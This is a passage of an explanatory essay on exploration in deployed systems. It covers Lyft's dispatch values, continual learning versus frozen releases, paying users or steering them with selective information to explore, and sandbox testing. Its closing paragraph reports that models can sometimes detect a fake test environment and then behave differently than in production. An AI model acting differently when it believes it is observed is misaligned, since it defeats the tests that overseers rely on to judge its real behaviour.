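where d is the length of the trip and γ the discount factor. Suppose that a driver's present position is worth $160 and that discounting is negligible. A $20 trip to a place worth $150 has a value of $10, while a $12 trip to a place worth $175 has a value of $27. A system that maximised the present fare would choose the first trip, and Lyft's prefers the second.

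Every few seconds, the system makes the set of matches with the highest total value, then uses the results to adjust its estimates of V. It never makes a match just to learn from it, so this is closer to learning by doing than to exploration. For places with little data, it also uses estimates for similar places and times. Lyft decided against deep neural networks for this part because they were not transparent enough for such a critical system.

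Lyft could not test the new system by giving it to half of its users, because moving drivers around a city affects everyone there. Instead, it switched the system on and off for a month in all its regions. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each test window had to last more than four hours. With the system on, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent and riders' cancellations by 3 percent, so the riders who lost out were those who needed a car while it was off. Lyft estimated the extra revenue from the system at more than $30 million a year.

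### Should a deployed system keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop freezing systems at release if the world is too complex for the system to have found the best policy in training and a trustworthy reward is still available in use. A program that already plays checkers perfectly, for example, has nothing more to learn. For most other systems, the world changes after release. Behdin and colleagues give four reasons: the system's own actions change it, as when Lyft moves a driver; outside conditions shift; the goals may change; and situations arise that training never covered.

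They cite Tab and Lyft as successes, but neither case isolates the benefit of continual learning. Lyft compared its new system with an older, short-sighted one, and Cursor compared a new Tab model with its predecessor. Neither company published a comparison with the same system frozen for a month. Behdin and colleagues made that kind of comparison with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, and found that a fixed policy fails while one that keeps learning can cope.

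The main argument for freezing is that developers can test a fixed system thoroughly and know that people will use the same system they tested. Frequent updates leave less time for testing. If a new version causes serious damage once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. A developer who releases a version every five hours releases about 1,750 a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such flaw in a year would be about 83 percent. Frequent releases also allow faster repairs, but only after someone has noticed the harm.

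Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed systems are not safe either, because they get worse as the world changes until a person retrains them. They recommend monitoring a learning system continuously and keeping an older policy ready to take over. Their argument against fixed systems is good when a system would be left alone for years, but weaker when it is retrained on a schedule with full tests each time, which they accept as a form of adaptation. Their main objection to scheduled retraining is that people, not the system, decide when to update, but a developer worried about safety may prefer that.

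Notes avoid some of this trouble. Tablan and colleagues point out that every change to the weights needs new training equipment and new safety tests, and may make the model forget other things. But notes also change behaviour, so testing a model without its notes does not fully cover the model with them. With notes from corrections, Mistral Large solved only 10 of the 13 tasks it could sometimes solve without notes, though chance could explain the loss.

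### The first user's loss and the later users' gain

Testing does not settle who should bear the cost of the trials that remain. In the two-method example, suppose that the new method is either good for every user's program or bad for every user's program, and that the company pays for the computing. The first user to receive the new method has a 0.45 chance of success instead of 0.5 and so loses 0.05 expected successes. If the trial succeeds, each later user has a 0.8 chance instead of 0.5. If it fails, they keep the known method. Each later user therefore gains

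0.45 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.135.

With one later user, the trial adds 0.085 successes in total, the same as when one person works for two periods. With 1,000 later users, it adds about 135 because copying extends the gain to all of them, but the first user alone still loses 0.05. More trials could raise each later user's gain to at most 0.175, the gain if the company knew for certain whether the method was good.

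If the method's quality instead varied independently from one user's programs to another's, users would learn nothing about their own programs from each other's trials, so only the user who bore the cost of a trial could gain from it.

Users who come back often can take turns going first. If 1,000 users face 1,000 separate questions of this kind and each goes first on one, each loses 0.05 once and gains 0.135 up to 999 times. Most people would presumably accept those terms, but they might object if a company ran all its trials on customers with free accounts and used the results only for paying customers.

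An average loss also doesn't show how bad a single failure can be. A poor Tab suggestion distracts a programmer for a moment, but a coding agent that tries an unfamiliar command might delete a database. *Safe exploration* means limiting trials to those whose worst result is tolerable. Trials that a user can reject or undo meet this standard most easily.

### Paying users to explore

The user often chooses the method, not the company. A navigation app can suggest a new route, but the driver decides whether to take it. *Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) studies a principal who faces a series of users, each of whom picks whatever looks best at the time and won't explore unless paid. The principal has to weigh these payments against the better results that exploration brings. The paper's examples include crowdsourced information and agencies that fund high-risk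 research.

If a success is worth 10, the first user in the two-method example loses 0.5 and needs a payment of at least that much. Suppose a platform keeps a tenth of the value of each success and users keep the rest. The platform then has to pay the first user 0.45 and loses another 0.05 from its own share. It gets 0.135 of each later user's gain, so it recovers the 0.5 after four later users. If only three come, the platform will not pay for the trial, even though the users as a group would gain from it.

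Payments may be unnecessary if users have different tastes. Someone who dislikes the known method will try the new one without being paid, and others can learn from the result. Chen, Frazier and Kempe write in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* that "heterogeneity provides free exploration". They show that when tastes fall into a limited number of types, both the payments and the total loss from imperfect choices stay below a fixed limit, however many users arrive. In an ordinary bandit problem, that loss grows with the logarithm of the number of users.

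### Persuading users with selective information

A platform that cannot pay users to explore may still know more than they do. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, worked out how much a planner should reveal to people who arrive one at a time and care only about their own results. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, explains the method and why revealing everything fails. Users who can see all earlier results choose whichever option has done best so far, so an option that looked slightly worse at the start may never be tried.

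To see how selective information works, suppose that the known method's success rate is also uncertain, and is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, for an average of 0.5. The platform has learned from earlier users which rate is correct. Nobody has tried the new method, which still has an average success rate of 0.45. If the platform reveals what it knows, the next user tries the new method only when the known method's rate is 0.3, which is half the time.

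Now suppose that the platform gives only a recommendation. It recommends the new method whenever the known one is poor, and also 60 percent of the time when the known one is good. In 100 such cases, 80 users receive that recommendation, 50 because the known method is poor and 30 for the sake of exploration. A user cannot tell which group he is in. For the 80 together, the known method's average success rate would be

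(50 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7)/80 = 0.45

exactly the same as the new method's, so the user has no reason to refuse. Slivkins proves that no other message could do better. If the platform explored any more often, users would do better to ignore it. (It should explore slightly less often if indifferent users prefer the known method.)

For more complicated problems, Slivkins describes a simpler approach: hiding a few experimental recommendations among many honest ones. A general formula gives a share of experiments low enough that users will still follow the recommendations. In this example the share is 2.5 percent, far below the 60 percent that an exact calculation allows, but the formula works with any learning algorithm and any pattern of results. Learning is slower by a factor that depends on users' initial beliefs and can be very large.

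*Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (Simchowitz and Slivkins, 2021) extended the idea to tasks with several steps, such as driving a route or following a course of medical treatment. Its algorithm can lead users to try every action in every situation that anyone can reach. Under the paper's main assumptions, the number of users it needs grows at most exponentially with the number of combinations of situation, action and step. With three situations, two actions and two steps, there are 12 combinations. If each complete plan were treated as a separate option, there would be 64 options, and the number of users could grow exponentially with that number instead.

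Schiffer and Sellke (2025), in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, found that early exploration can be much faster when people can adjust their choices slightly. If the options are separate, like two roads, a little new information rarely changes anyone's choice, and the first phase of exploration can take exponentially long as the number of dimensions grows. If the choice varies smoothly, like a dose, a little information shifts it slightly. The platform learns from that small change and can then persuade the next person to go further. In this case, the number of users Schiffer and Sellke's algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

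### What users know

Selective information cannot start exploration in the original two-method example if users know their place in the queue. The first user knows that the platform has no results yet, so any recommendation of the new method must be an experiment, and he refuses it. The second user can work out that the first refused. He also knows that the platform learned nothing from the known method, whose success rate is certain to be 0.5, so he refuses too, as does everyone after him. Slivkins proves more generally that the platform can succeed only if results from the favoured option could make the other one look better.

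This obstacle disappears if users don't know their place in the queue. Suppose there are two users, and neither knows who is first. The platform recommends the new method to the first user, and to the second only if the first succeeded. In 100 such pairs, all 100 first users receive the recommendation and 45 succeed, so 45 second users also receive it, and 36 of them succeed. That makes 81 successes in 145 recommendations, or about 56 percent. The known method succeeds 50 percent of the time, so both users should follow the recommendation when they receive it.

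*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) shows that users' uncertainty about their place in the sequence can replace much of what earlier theories assumed. Users may disagree about which options are likely to be good, the platform need not know what they believe, and conditions may change over time. Roughly, it is enough that users think every option has some real chance of being the best and that the 113,495th user, for example, is unsure of their position by about 500 places. Then no user can gain much by ignoring the platform's recommendations if everyone else follows them.

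The opposite problem is users who know too much, such as drivers who hear traffic reports on the radio or diners who hear about restaurants from friends. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which the first option pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, and the second pays 1 with a 40 percent chance and otherwise nothing. Each user has an even chance of privately seeing all earlier results. If the first option pays more than 0.4, as it does 60 percent of the time, users who have seen this will refuse the second. The platform cannot tell who they are, so it cannot make a recommendation to explore that every user would follow. Chakarov and colleagues prove that a more informative message can still produce enough exploration in this example, but that in some other cases no message can.

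### The objection to withholding information

The theory of selective information assumes that users know how the platform makes its recommendations and trust it to follow that rule. Slivkins acknowledges that real people may dislike being singled out for an experiment, or refuse advice that comes without evidence. Selective information also raises a moral objection. Bimpikis, Papanastasiou and Savva (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Exploration*, describe their own policy as one that "strategically obfuscates past data". In the example with the uncertain known method, the platform knowingly steers 30 of the 80 users who receive the recommendation to a 45 percent chance of success, when the known method would have given them a 70 percent chance.

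Full disclosure would have given the user an overall 0.575 chance of success, but he has only 0.5. The difference of 0.075 is exactly the expected loss from exploration, which he bears because information is withheld from him. A defender could answer that he would also have a 0.5 chance with no advice, so nobody is worse off on average for listening, and that later users gain from the trial. When a platform compensates users with money, it bears the cost itself, and users can see what they are agreeing to. However, Schiffer and Sellke note that regulation or ethics may rule out payment in some settings.

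An average benefit may not be enough to justify a policy of exploration. Simchowitz and Slivkins use clinical trials as an example of exploration for the sake of others, but doctors ordinarily explain a trial's risks before asking patients to agree to it. A patient who agreed only because the hospital had hidden earlier results would have grounds for complaint, even if the hospital's policy was good for patients as a group.

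Many deployed AI systems can explore without paying or persuading users, because users do not choose the method. A Lyft rider cannot tell which algorithm found the car, and a programmer does not pick the version of Composer that answers. In the theory, users can refuse to explore, which limits how much exploration a platform can impose. In these deployed systems, the main limit is that dissatisfied customers may leave, but they can do so only if they notice that something has gone wrong. Asking for volunteers, or offering a stable version to those who want one, would restore some of the user's freedom to refuse.

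### Exploring in a sandbox first

A *sandbox* is a copy of the working environment in which mistakes do no lasting harm. In *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored office, image-editing and other software before it received any tasks. It worked through the menus and buttons one at a time, restarting the program whenever it returned to an earlier point. It stored each procedure that worked and recorded what it repeatedly failed to do, so that it could later give up early instead of wasting the user's time. On long tasks its success rate was about 30 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the best existing agents. The exploration used computing time but did not harm any user's work.

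In the two-method example, a sandbox test that correctly identifies the new method as good or bad 90 percent of the time is as informative as one trial on a real user. Running the test first means the first user gains 0.135 like everyone else, instead of losing 0.05. A less accurate test helps less, and a test below about 56 percent accuracy does not help at all, because even a favourable result would not make the new method look better than the known one.

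Repeating a test in a sandbox corrects for bad luck, but not for differences between the sandbox and the real world. The user is the hardest part to copy. Federico Cassano of Cursor explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then behave differently than they do in production. A developer can use a sandbox to rule out methods that break things, but still needs some programmers who are willing to receive an edit to learn whether programmers will keep it.
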